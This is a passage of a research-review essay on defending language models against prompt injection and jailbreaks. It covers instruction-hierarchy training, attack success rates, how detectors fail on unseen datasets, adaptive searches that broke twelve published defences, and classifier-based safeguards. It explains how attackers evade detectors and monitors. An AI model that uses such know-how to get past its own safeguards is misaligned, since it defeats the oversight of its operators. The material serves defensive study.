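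*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise rule for which instructions a model should follow when they conflict. The rule starts with all possible answers and goes through the sources of instructions from highest to lowest priority, keeping only the answers that satisfy each source's instructions. If a source's instructions would leave no answers, the model should ignore the conflicting ones. So if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse.

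This rule states the intended behaviour without mentioning any particular attack, and prompt injection otherwise lacks such a statement. But no code in the model carries out the rule. Instead, training changes the weights so that text with a higher-ranking label tends to have more influence on the answer. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that correct labels then become a security requirement, because an attacker who gets a privileged label onto a web page's text gains that influence too. Blocking reserved tokens prevents only exact forgeries of such labels.

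Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on attacks generated during training. They used simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a password secret. An attacking model without safeguards wrote a message that conflicted with the task, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, read the grade and revised the message until it ran out of attempts. The attacking model never changed, but its attacks got harder because GPT-5-Mini got better at resisting them. Some tasks rewarded GPT-5-Mini for answering harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without these tasks, it refused far more often.

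After retraining, the share of conflicts the model resolved correctly, averaged over 16 tests, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections, it rose from 44% to 100%. People who could revise their attacks still succeeded more often than the fixed prompts did. The researchers recruited 127 testers and offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type, shared among those who succeeded. Testers beat the original model on 36.2% of their tasks and the retrained one on 11.7%, although they made more attempts against the retrained one. Adding a second model to check the answers reduced that rate to 7.1%.

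The training made GPT-5-Mini modestly worse at chat. It gave a better answer than an older OpenAI model in 66% of chats, down from 71%. An automated attacker that kept training against the finished model also became steadily more successful, as the attackers in Go had.

Other tests had less favourable results. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evaluations from 2024 and 2025 in which commercial models often let a user's request override the system's instructions. Google DeepMind (2025) trained its Gemini models on automatically generated injections. SecurityWeek reports that, in a test with emails, the success rate of one adaptive attack fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 but was still 53.6% on Gemini 2.5.

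### Prompt-injection rates in 2026

The best reply to David C is that these rates have since fallen much further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes adversarial training with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's tests with injections in web pages and other outside content, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, making successful injections about 18 times rarer. When users tried to override higher-ranking instructions, the share that failed reached 99.99%. However, OpenAI used GPT-Red for both the training and these tests, so the figures mainly show protection against attacks like those used in training.

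There is some evidence that such protection carries over to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI also tested Astra with jailbreaks from attackers it had kept out of training, and Astra did better than earlier models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in an outside test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the Claude models released in September achieved the company's best result yet on an external injection test.

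How often attacks succeed varies widely with what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts worked 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards around the model lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

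Some of the lowest figures also depend on such safeguards. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without the safeguards and 0.5% with them. The lower rate is therefore better evidence about the whole product than about how well training had patched the model.

Progress has also been uneven. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's test but fell between two earlier models in coding and computer use. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Both assessments can be right, because the average result on one set of attacks can improve while another kind of attack gets easier.

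The Decoder reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, up to 2.3% of real scenarios could be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Attackers also don't choose at random, and in 2025 researchers got past twelve published defences by adapting their attacks.

Engineers can also build information about the source of each piece of text into the model itself. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Tong Wu and colleagues to add a learned marker for the source to the numbers that represent each token. The model then doesn't have to infer a sentence's source from the surrounding text. But it still learns from examples how to use the marker, and a sentence marked as data can still affect what the model does, so the marker doesn't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

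David C claims that developers can't rule out prompt injection, and a low success rate doesn't refute that. OpenAI itself said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. But the new rates still matter to someone deciding whether to use a model. If each attempt against Astra succeeded independently with a probability of 0.21%, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of success. That would stop someone who can try only once or twice, but someone who can send thousands of emails to an assistant that reads them all would still get through. Limits on the assistant's actions could make such a success harmless.

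## How well do detectors trained on known attacks catch new ones?

Adversarial training changes the targeted model. A defender can instead leave that model unchanged and train a separate detector, but only on known attacks. An attack that is new to the detector is easier to defend against if nobody designed it to evade that detector.

### How to build a detector

Researchers usually take a detector's malicious training examples from public collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections, and its harmless ones from emails or ordinary questions to chatbots.

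The simplest detectors count words and pairs of words. Training gives each word or pair a weight, which is positive if it is more common in attacks, and an input's score depends on the total of these weights. A more powerful detector starts from a small language model, such as Microsoft's DeBERTa, that has already learned about language from ordinary text. Training then adjusts the model's weights until it separates attacks from harmless inputs.

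A probe works differently. As a large language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. In the smallest version of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, each list has 4,096 numbers. The defender takes the list h for the last token of the user's message, when the model has processed the whole message, and computes a score:

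s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training sets the constant b and the list w, which has one weight for each number in h. The score is always between 0 and 1. A probe takes almost no extra compute if the model is already processing the text, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use one.

To set the threshold t, defenders commonly try many values on labelled examples kept out of training and choose the one with the highest F1. This measure combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are malicious:

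F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious input a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on a threshold, so a detector with a high AUC can still perform badly in use if the defender chooses a poor threshold.

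### Leaving a whole dataset out of training

Researchers usually test a detector on a random sample of labelled examples held out from training. On this test, detectors of malicious prompts often have an AUC above 0.99. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) argues that the test is too easy because the sample comes from the same datasets as the training examples.

Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain requests for harmful help, jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool results, and attempts to make a model reveal a password. Fomin used the collection to train and test probes in two ways. The ordinary test split the prompts at random into five parts and used each part to test a probe trained on the other four. The harder test left out each dataset in turn and used it to test a probe trained on the other 17.

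For Llama 3.1, the AUC fell from 0.996 in the ordinary test to 0.912 in the harder one. This means the chance that the detector ranked a harmless prompt as more suspicious than a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, the drop in AUC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165, and it was largest for the smallest model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 2 billion weights.

Results for single datasets varied much more. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although the requests are similar. It caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, a set of attacks placed in tool results, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them. A defender therefore can't predict much about how a detector will do elsewhere from how it did on one dataset and one model.

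### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

Suppose all the harmless emails in a training set come from Enron, an energy company whose staff emails are public, and all the attacks come from a game in which players try to extract a password. A detector could then learn that office emails are harmless and that messages about passwords are malicious. It would classify a random sample of the same data perfectly, but in use it would let through an injection written as an office email and block a message from a customer who had forgotten a password.

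Fomin's collection contains many such shortcuts. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also reveals whether the prompt is an attack. The Enron emails show how this can cause errors. The detector flagged 0.8% of them when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. Without the Enron emails, most of the emails in the training data contained injections, so the detector may have learned to treat an email as a sign of an attack.

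To see how easily a detector could identify the datasets, Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Fomin then looked for shortcuts in the attack detector itself, using a sparse autoencoder. This tool converts activations into a much longer list of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. If w_j is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is missing, the feature's retention is

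r_j = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) / w_j over all datasets i

Retention is near 1 if a feature matters about as much whichever dataset is missing, and near 0 if its weight came mostly from a single dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5 and were counted as shortcuts. One of them looked like a good sign of an attack because it appeared much more often in attacks than in harmless prompts, but it kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was missing. The cutoff is arbitrary. Shortcuts make up 28% of the 50 features with a cutoff of 0.5, 14% with 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

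Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the drop in AUC, although they seem an obvious explanation. Deleting all 14 features barely changed the results, because the detector could get the same information from other features.

Fomin also tried seven remedies:

- One trained the detector while penalising it for any information that would identify the dataset. Accuracy on unseen datasets rose by 0.4 percentage points.
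- Another removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, which lowered accuracy by 1.75 points.
- Two gave prompts from large datasets less weight, and another balanced the categories of attack. These lowered accuracy by between 0.5 and 1.0 points.
- Another balanced malicious and harmless prompts and made almost no difference.
- The last, tested on Google's Gemma 3, deleted the shortcut features and gained 0.7 points.

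None of these came close to closing the gap. Fomin didn't try every setting, so one of them might do more with better tuning.

The second remedy, removing the directions that identify the dataset, is the most informative failure. It raised detection of one set of email injections by 21.4 points but lowered detection of the InjecAgent attacks by 34.4 points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify the dataset must also contain information about attacks. This is plausible because an injection in a tool result looks different from a question to a chatbot, and part of that difference is evidence of an attack. Removing everything that distinguishes the datasets also removes some of that evidence.

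### Comparison with released detectors

Fomin compared the Llama probe with two detectors from Meta that anyone can download: Prompt Guard 2, which looks for injections and jailbreaks, and Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content. Fomin also compared the probe with asking Llama 3.1 whether each prompt was safe. To make the comparisons fair, Fomin set the probe's threshold each time so that its false positive rate matched the other detector's. Fomin always tested the probe on datasets it hadn't trained on.

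| Detector | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Injections in outside content caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% |

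Fomin emphasises the probe's lead on injections in outside content, but at the strictest setting Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many of them as the probe did. Llama Guard was far better at the task Meta built it for. No detector in the table caught even two thirds of jailbreaks or of injections in outside content.

Two detectors made specifically for prompt injection had opposite problems. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught just 8% of injections in outside content, while deepset's caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

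The judge caught between 11% and 93% of injections, depending on which of four versions of the instructions Fomin gave it. When told to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% but also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

A detector can also fail on new harmless inputs, and testing it on random samples won't reveal this either. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a DeBERTa classifier that scored an F1 of 0.988 on familiar data and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in it. The classifier flagged 31.4% of another 872 harmless prompts, from public collections, about subjects such as security, system prompts and prompt design. A simpler word-counting detector gave a score of 0.85 to a harmless request in the benchmark for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks.

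Moving the threshold doesn't solve this. In a larger set that also included harmless prompts written for the benchmark, about a third scored above 0.9, well within the range of scores for real attacks. Shire and Kim retrained the classifier five times and tried every threshold. At thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the classifier flagged an average of at least 22.6% of the public prompts.

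Words and sentence forms that are common in attacks account for some of these errors. A list of suspicious phrases that caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test flagged 22.9% of the harmless security prompts. DeBERTa flagged harmless prompts more than twice as often if they contained certain instruction-like phrases, such as a request to play a role. But the source of the prompt still made a difference after Shire and Kim accounted for these phrases. When they added 419 harmless security prompts to the training data, the false alarm rate on similar prompts written for the benchmark fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at about 31%.

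These prompts are deliberately difficult, and Shire and Kim warn that the rates don't predict how often the detector would raise a false alarm in ordinary traffic. The rates matter most to a company whose customers often write about security. A smaller classifier, DistilBERT, did poorly on other subjects, catching only 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming terms and flagging about a quarter of harmless legal texts.

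### Attack types missing from the training data

A new dataset may still contain familiar kinds of attack. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) generated 5,441 prompts and tested detectors on three kinds of attack that were kept out of training: those in encoded or disguised text, those that split an instruction into parts, and those in other languages.

With a random split of the training data, a DeBERTa classifier labeled every test prompt correctly, but 70.1% of those prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. On the test set that included attack types missing from training, its accuracy fell to 75.5%, while labeling every prompt malicious would have scored 66%. All the attacks it missed were of the new types. In repeated runs, it caught 88.1% of the split instructions but only 18.2% of the encoded attacks. Neither more training examples of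 the familiar types nor a larger model helped.

ProtectAI's detector caught all 300 encoded attacks, which Akhi attributes to broader training data. But it also flagged 88% of a small set of harmless texts in similar encodings, apparently because it had learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of an attack. When Akhi added 24 of the missing attacks to DeBERTa's training data, that classifier started catching them but also flagged harmless encoded text. This would be acceptable for a company whose users never send encoded text, but a programming assistant would block many honest users.

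*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared many detectors on several unseen datasets and found that no design was best on all of them. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, DeBERTa caught 74% of attacks from familiar sources but 34% of those in the first unseen dataset. On another dataset, where the harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks, a word-counting detector had the best overall accuracy. The training set had only 694 prompts, so a larger one might give better results.

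Akinrele and Gowda found the same pattern in a released detector they hadn't trained themselves, a scanner built on ProtectAI's classifier. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught none of the attacks in the set with misleading harmless prompts. On a more conventional set of injections, it caught more than any of the leading detectors they compared it with.

### More favourable results

Some recent detectors have done much better. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that many harmless inputs contain instructions. For example, a grammar tool might send a writing assistant an instruction to simplify long sentences, and a detector that looks for any instruction will flag this. Their detector instead classifies an input as conflicting with the assistant's task, supporting it, or containing no relevant instruction.

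It does this with the model's attention, the numbers that determine how strongly each token draws on every other token. For each pair of a token from the input and a token from the higher-priority instruction, the detector collects the attention values from every layer. A small neural network processes each pair, averages the results and chooses one of the three classes. Unlike most detectors, it therefore takes into account what the model is supposed to be doing.

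Jia and colleagues trained the detector on four fields, such as coding and shopping, and tested it on four others, including messaging and social media. It classified almost every input correctly as an attack or not. On IHEval, a benchmark from other researchers, it missed at most 3% of attacks that arrived through tools. It did worse when a user's request broke a rule in the system prompt, such as a ban on commas, missing 4% to 16% of these cases depending on the model and the version of the detector.

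OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the examples for all eight fields by the same method, so the unseen fields were new in subject but probably similar in style. The tool attacks in IHEval are better evidence because Jia and colleagues didn't write them. Comparing an input with the task may well be a real improvement, but the detector made the most errors on the one test scored without their own examples.

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, studied injections that stay inactive until a later event in the conversation. Their detector, DeFuse, examines a document 15 words at a time and scores the whole document by its highest-scoring passage, so a long text around a short attack doesn't lower the score. It had an AUC of 0.9994 and caught 99.6% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Three released detectors, not trained on such attacks, caught between 13%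 and 53%.

The comparison mostly measures how much it helps to train on examples similar to the test attacks. A single program generated the delayed attacks for both training and testing from a fixed set of sentence patterns. The released detectors also did far better after retraining on that program's output, and Szczepaniak and colleagues describe these gains as "strictly in-distribution". DeFuse is good evidence that a very lightweight detector can recognise a known family of attacks, but it provides little evidence about how well such a detector would recognise a new family.

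Even for that family, the results changed when the researchers moved from separate documents to a working AI agent. Without a defence, 34.3% of attacks succeeded. DeFuse gave so many harmless tool results nearly the maximum score that no threshold gave a false positive rate of exactly 1%. The researchers therefore used a much stricter threshold, and 25.8% of attacks still succeeded. When they allowed a false positive rate of 5%, only 3.0% succeeded.

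The released detectors also ranked differently in the document and agent tests. PIShield, a probe, caught the fewest attacks in documents but reduced the success rate of attacks on the agent to 9.7%. With Prompt Guard 2, the best of the three on documents, 22.7% of attacks on the agent still succeeded. Both tests used the same family of attacks, but the agent received long tool results instead of short documents.

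### Attacks that work and attacks that fail

Results can also differ because detectors respond to different things. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five methods that use a model's internal state. They gave each of two models 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format, and separated the attacks the model followed from those it didn't.

On a Qwen model, PIShield recognised failed attacks (AUC 0.898) better than successful ones (0.637). Attention Tracker, which measures how far an injection draws the model's attention away from its original task, was better at recognising successful attacks (0.949) than failed ones (0.691). The pattern was the same on a Gemma model, although PIShield did better there on both kinds.

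A benchmark full of attacks that the model would have ignored therefore favours PIShield, and one full of successful attacks favours Attention Tracker. On the Qwen model the two detectors had almost the same AUC over all the attacks, 0.793 and 0.794, even though they differed greatly in practical value. A defender who only wants to prevent harm needs to catch the successful attacks, but failed ones can still matter to someone who wants to identify an attacker before a later attempt works. Gupta and Tembey had to adapt the methods to a common format, so their results don't show which original detector is best.

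### Decades of new malware

Makers of antivirus software have faced new attacks for much longer, and researchers in that field measure how well a detector catches them by training it on older files and testing it on newer ones. In 2019, Feargus Pendlebury, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues published TESSERACT, a system for running such tests on malware detectors. Earlier researchers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 for detecting malicious Android apps, but many had mixed apps from different years at random, so their training data might include later versions of the malware in the test.

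Pendlebury and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016, using about 129,000 apps in total. The detectors did much worse than the published scores suggested.

They also required malicious and harmless apps to come from the same period. Otherwise, a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by checking for functions that exist only in a recent version of Android. Fomin later examined the same kind of shortcut in prompts, where a detector can learn to recognize which dataset a prompt came from.

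Later work has confirmed that detectors lose accuracy quickly. In 2023, Yizheng Chen, Zhoujie Ding and David Wagner trained a detector on a year of Android apps and saw its F1 score fall from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Detectors also lost accuracy over time on LAMDA, a 2025 collection of more than a million Android apps spanning twelve years.

EMBER2024, a dataset of more than 3.2 million files in six formats, splits its files by date and adds a harder test on malicious files that a group of antivirus products missed at first. Detectors did worse on these than on ordinary new malware, partly because the files were chosen for having escaped detection. The result therefore shows how detectors do on difficult cases, not on a typical new file.

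The malware results may overstate how much detectors decline on attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Malware writers can run antivirus products on their own computers and change a file until it passes, so some of the decline comes from deliberate evasion. But harmless apps also change, and a detector has to keep up with both. For language models, training a detector on last year's prompts and testing it on this year's would show how fast it goes out of date. The prompt studies above withheld datasets, subjects or attack types instead, which is a reasonable substitute but doesn't measure this.

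### A million requests

TESSERACT also requires the test to contain a realistic share of malware. Nearly half of the prompts in Fomin's collection are malicious, but in most services almost all users are honest. When attacks are that rare, false alarms can far outnumber true ones, as with the expenses claims.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are jailbreaks. At its default threshold, Fomin's Llama probe caught 71% of jailbreaks from unseen datasets and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. The expected numbers of alarms are:

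- true alarms: 100 × 0.71 = 71
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.068 ≈ 68,000

Only about one alarm in 960 is real. If the service blocks everything the detector flags, it rejects 68,000 legitimate requests to stop 71 attacks, and 29 attacks still get through.

A false positive rate of 0.05% with the same detection rate would produce about 500 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in eight would be real. A few people could check all 571 alarms by hand. But the same detector usually can't reach such a low rate without missing more attacks. When Fomin tightened the probe's threshold until it flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, it caught only 20.4% of jailbreaks. At those rates, this example would have 20 true alarms and about 4,000 false ones.

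A detector with a high F1 can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa classifier had an F1 of 0.988, but they calculated that its precision would be 7% in traffic with 999 harmless requests for each attack, even with familiar kinds of input. At that precision, 93 out of every 100 alarms would be false.

A much larger share of a detector's alarms are correct when attacks are common. If a tenth of the million requests were jailbreaks, as might happen on a service popular with attackers, Fomin's probe at its default threshold would raise 71,000 true alarms and 61,200 false ones. The probe could then help choose which accounts to investigate, but it would still be too inaccurate to block requests automatically.

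## What happens when the attacker tests against the detector?

Fomin and colleagues measured detectors on attacks not written to evade them. An adaptive attacker can test an input against the detector and revise it until it gets through. The detection rate on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how often such an attacker will succeed.

Suppose the company with the expenses program tests its detector on 1,000 old cases of splitting, and the detector catches all but ten. An employee who finds one of the ten patterns it missed can use that pattern every month, and the detector will miss every one of those claims. The employee can find a pattern without knowing how the detector works, by filing a small split claim, waiting to see whether an auditor calls, and splitting the next claim differently if one does.

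A fixed test takes a sample of inputs that achieve the attacker's goal and measures the share that the detector scores above its threshold. The attacker needs only one such input that scores at or below the threshold. A high detection rate may make that input harder to find, but no test on a sample can show that none exists.

### Ten detectors of altered images

Researchers learned this with images first. They had struggled to make classifiers label altered images correctly, so several groups tried to detect those images instead, hoping they differed measurably from natural ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows how the defender trained it but has no copy, and one who has a complete copy.

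One detector added an eleventh label, "adversarial", to a network that recognised the ten handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of altered images from an attacker who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then searched for altered images that the new network would label as the wrong digit instead of "adversarial". They succeeded every time, and on average they had to change each image only 10% more than was needed to fool the unprotected network.

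Carlini and Wagner got past the other nine detectors too. Five of the ten made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images such as digits. Small colour photographs altered to get past the detectors still looked the same as the originals. Six detectors also did much worse than their designers believed against an attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the designers had. The detectors had mostly learned to recognise particular attacks, much as Fomin's probes learned to recognise particular datasets.

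### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to expect these failures, which suggests they were not just bad luck with ten designs.

The distance between two images could be, for example, the largest difference in any colour value. A classifier is robust at distance ε on an image if it correctly labels every image within ε of it. A detector, in Tramèr's sense, is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε on an image if it labels that image correctly and, for every other image within ε, either labels it correctly or rejects it. Without the first condition, a detector that rejects everything would count as robust.

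Tramèr proves that anyone who has a detector robust at distance ε can use it to build a classifier robust at ε/2. Given an image x̂ that an attacker may have altered, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

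Suppose x is a picture of a cat, and an attacker has altered it by at most ε/2 to make x̂. If the detector gives x̂ a label, that label must be "cat", because x̂ is well within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find something, because the original picture lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image x′ first, but x′ can't be far from the original:

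d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepted x′, which is within ε of x, so it must have labelled x′ "cat" as well. The classifier is therefore right in every case.

Conversely, a similar argument lets a defender turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε, by rejecting any image within ε/2 of another image that the classifier labels differently. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many.

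The classifier is usually far too slow to run. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 colour values. If each value can move up to four steps in either direction, the search covers 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits.

Even so, the result helps in judging claims about detectors. The slow classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector already used, and researchers don't know how to make a classifier more robust just by giving it more computing time. The evidence suggests that robustness is limited mainly by a shortage of data. A claim about a detector should therefore be as surprising as the matching claim about a classifier. For example, a detector that is robust on 90% of images when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255 implies a classifier that is robust on 90% of images at 4 steps. The best classifier Tramèr knew of at 4 steps,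 trained without extra data, managed about 79%.

Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and the reported results for 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One implied classifier was robust on 75% of images at a distance where the best known classifier managed 30%. Another detector's designers said it could withstand changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker who can change an image that much can often turn it into a different digit, so no detector could reliably give the right answer.

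This doesn't prove the 12 claims false, since they could rest on a major advance in classification that went unnoticed. But most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

Detectors still have an advantage because they can cover changes twice as large as classifiers can. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. One certified classifier was robust to changes of up to 4 steps on 39% of images, and a certified detector was robust to changes of up to 8 steps on 37%.

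The proof only works if distance is measured so that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The usual measure for a sticker on a stop sign, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't have this property. Someone who writes to a chatbot also doesn't have to stay close to any original text. For language models, the theorem therefore gives reason to be suspicious of bold claims but doesn't refute them.

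### Handling an attack without detecting it

Mitigation means giving a correct output even when the input is an attack, whether or not the defender detects it. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* that, for classification, a defender who can achieve detection can also achieve mitigation, and vice versa.

The equivalence can fail for generative models, which produce text or other content and often have many correct outputs. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is provably impossible, if certain cryptographic tools exist. The running total in the expenses program is loosely similar, because it limits what a fraudster can collect without anyone having to decide whether an employee meant to split a claim.

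*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, an October 2026 rewrite of Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), proves that a defence that does extra computation after it receives an input can be stronger than any fixed model. This gives some theoretical support for letting a model think longer about a suspicious request. But neither version shows that detecting ordinary jailbreaks is impossible, because a task constructed for a proof may have little in common with a chatbot's work.

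### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested defences for language models as Carlini and Wagner had tested defences for image models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

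The researchers used four kinds of search, each of which tries an input, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next input. One uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help. Another trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for attempts that come closer to the goal. A third works like evolution, with a language model rewriting the most promising attempts. The fourth relies on people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

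Four of the defences were prompt-injection detectors. The researchers tested them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an AI agent reads emails, calendars and other documents that may contain injections. These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the evolutionary search | Median tries before a success | Ordinary tasks completed |
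|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard, which had looked perfect in the fixed test. PIGuard made the attacker's work harder, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a detector. Prompt Guard hardly affected either the agent's work or the attacker's.

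A fixed test can be just as misleading about a model without a detector. The fixed attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded 75% of the time.

The other eight defences did no better. Against two that repeat the user's request or mark which text to trust, the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers trained to resist injections. They had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this result to early work on images, where training on attacks prepared in advance also failed.

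Two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from an injection. Against a Llama model with this defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the researchers gave it no information about MELON, and 95% of the time when they gave it full information.

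People did better than the automated search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Most attempts failed, but a defence that stops nearly every attempt can still fail against a large enough group of attackers. In the competition's tests of MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions worked for each of the six models.

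Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions, so a detector that flagged them would also flag a lot of legitimate text. Adding more detectors didn't help enough either. Nasr and colleagues still call detectors "useful—but limited", because they are easy to add and can block unsophisticated attacks.

### How much help did the attackers have?

One objection to these tests is that real attackers rarely work under such good conditions. The automated search received the detector's confidence score after each of up to 800 tries per scenario. Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take, so they also assumed that attackers have a lot of computing power. Someone who hides an injection in a web page normally sees neither the detector's score nor what the agent did after reading the page.

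This objection is weaker on the number of tries, since the search typically needed fewer than 50 when it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Getting the score can also be easy, because anyone can download ProtectAI's detector or Prompt Guard and test attacks on a private copy, as malware writers do with antivirus products. The people in the competition didn't know which defence they faced, if any, although they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions.

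The objection is much stronger when only the owner can run the detector. An attacker then has to test on the owner's system, may learn only whether it blocked a request, and risks losing their account.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence that such a detector can withstand attack comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built detectors solely to stop a model from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

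The researchers began with a "constitution", a list of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. For example, it may explain high-school chemistry but may not help someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model without safeguards then wrote requests and answers for every category. The researchers also translated and reworded these examples and combined them with known jailbreak techniques. This gave them as many examples as they wanted of both permitted and prohibited content, including harmless questions about chemistry. They could also cover a new danger by writing a new rule, without waiting for someone to attack.

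One classifier checked the user's request. Another scored the model's answer as the model wrote it and cut the answer off if the score rose too high.

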